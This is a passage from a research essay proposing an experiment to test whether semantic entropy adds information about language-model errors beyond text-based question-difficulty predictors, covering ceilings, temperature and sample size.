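*Are You Doubtful?* (2024) compares text features with model uncertainty as predictors of the difficulty of multiple-choice questions, not of a model's own errors. On three datasets, both kinds of feature were useful, and adding uncertainty to text improved predictions significantly. Uncertainty didn't fully account for some aspects of difficulty, such as complex language. This suggests that text and uncertainty each add information about difficulty that the other lacks. Errors on open questions could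 behave differently, and the study didn't use the semantic entropy of freely written answers as a feature.

### A test that could settle the question

The most useful experiment would compare four predictors on the same model and questions:

- a text-only predictor that uses the question's embedding, format and topic
- semantic entropy
- a combination of the two
- the model's success rate on repeated answers to the same question, as an approximate ceiling.

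The text-only predictor should be as strong as possible, since a weak one would make semantic entropy look better than it is. It would need thousands of labelled questions, and the researcher should check whether more training data still improves it. It should also be small, as in the work of Seo and colleagues, because a large model might know the answers and add information about which facts language models tend to learn. A second version could add popularity, to measure its contribution separately.

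Each question should have one clear answer, and a judge model checked against human graders should grade the replies. The researcher would then fit the combined predictor on one set of questions and test it on another, as in the test of incremental value over length. Even if the text-only predictor and semantic entropy had equal AUROCs, a gain from combining them would show that they contain different information.

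To estimate the ceiling, a researcher would grade many more answers to each question, produced with the same settings as the answer being predicted. These answers should be separate from both the graded answer and the ten used for semantic entropy, so that chance variation in one set doesn't carry over to another. Using too few extra answers would make the estimate too low. In the earlier example, where a model gets half the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the true ceiling is 0.90, but a success rate based on one other answer would have an AUROC of only 0.82.

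The ceiling also depends on temperature. At 0.1, as in the standard test, the model's success rate on most questions is close to 0 or 1, so the ceiling is close to 1. At a temperature of 1, chance plays a larger part and the ceiling is lower. Repeating the experiment with graded answers sampled at that temperature would show how much of the gap between semantic entropy's AUROC and 1 is due to errors that could not be predicted from the question alone.

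Reliably detecting a small gain would require a test set of several thousand questions, far more than the 33 held-out runs in Bulut's similar test. Even with roughly 4,000 questions, the sampling error of a single AUROC is about 0.01.

Finally, the researcher should repeat the comparison within each topic and format. If adding semantic entropy improves the text-only predictor overall but not within topics, it mainly helps identify topics where the model often errs. If it also improves prediction among questions of the same topic and format, it must contain information about which of those questions the model will get wrong.
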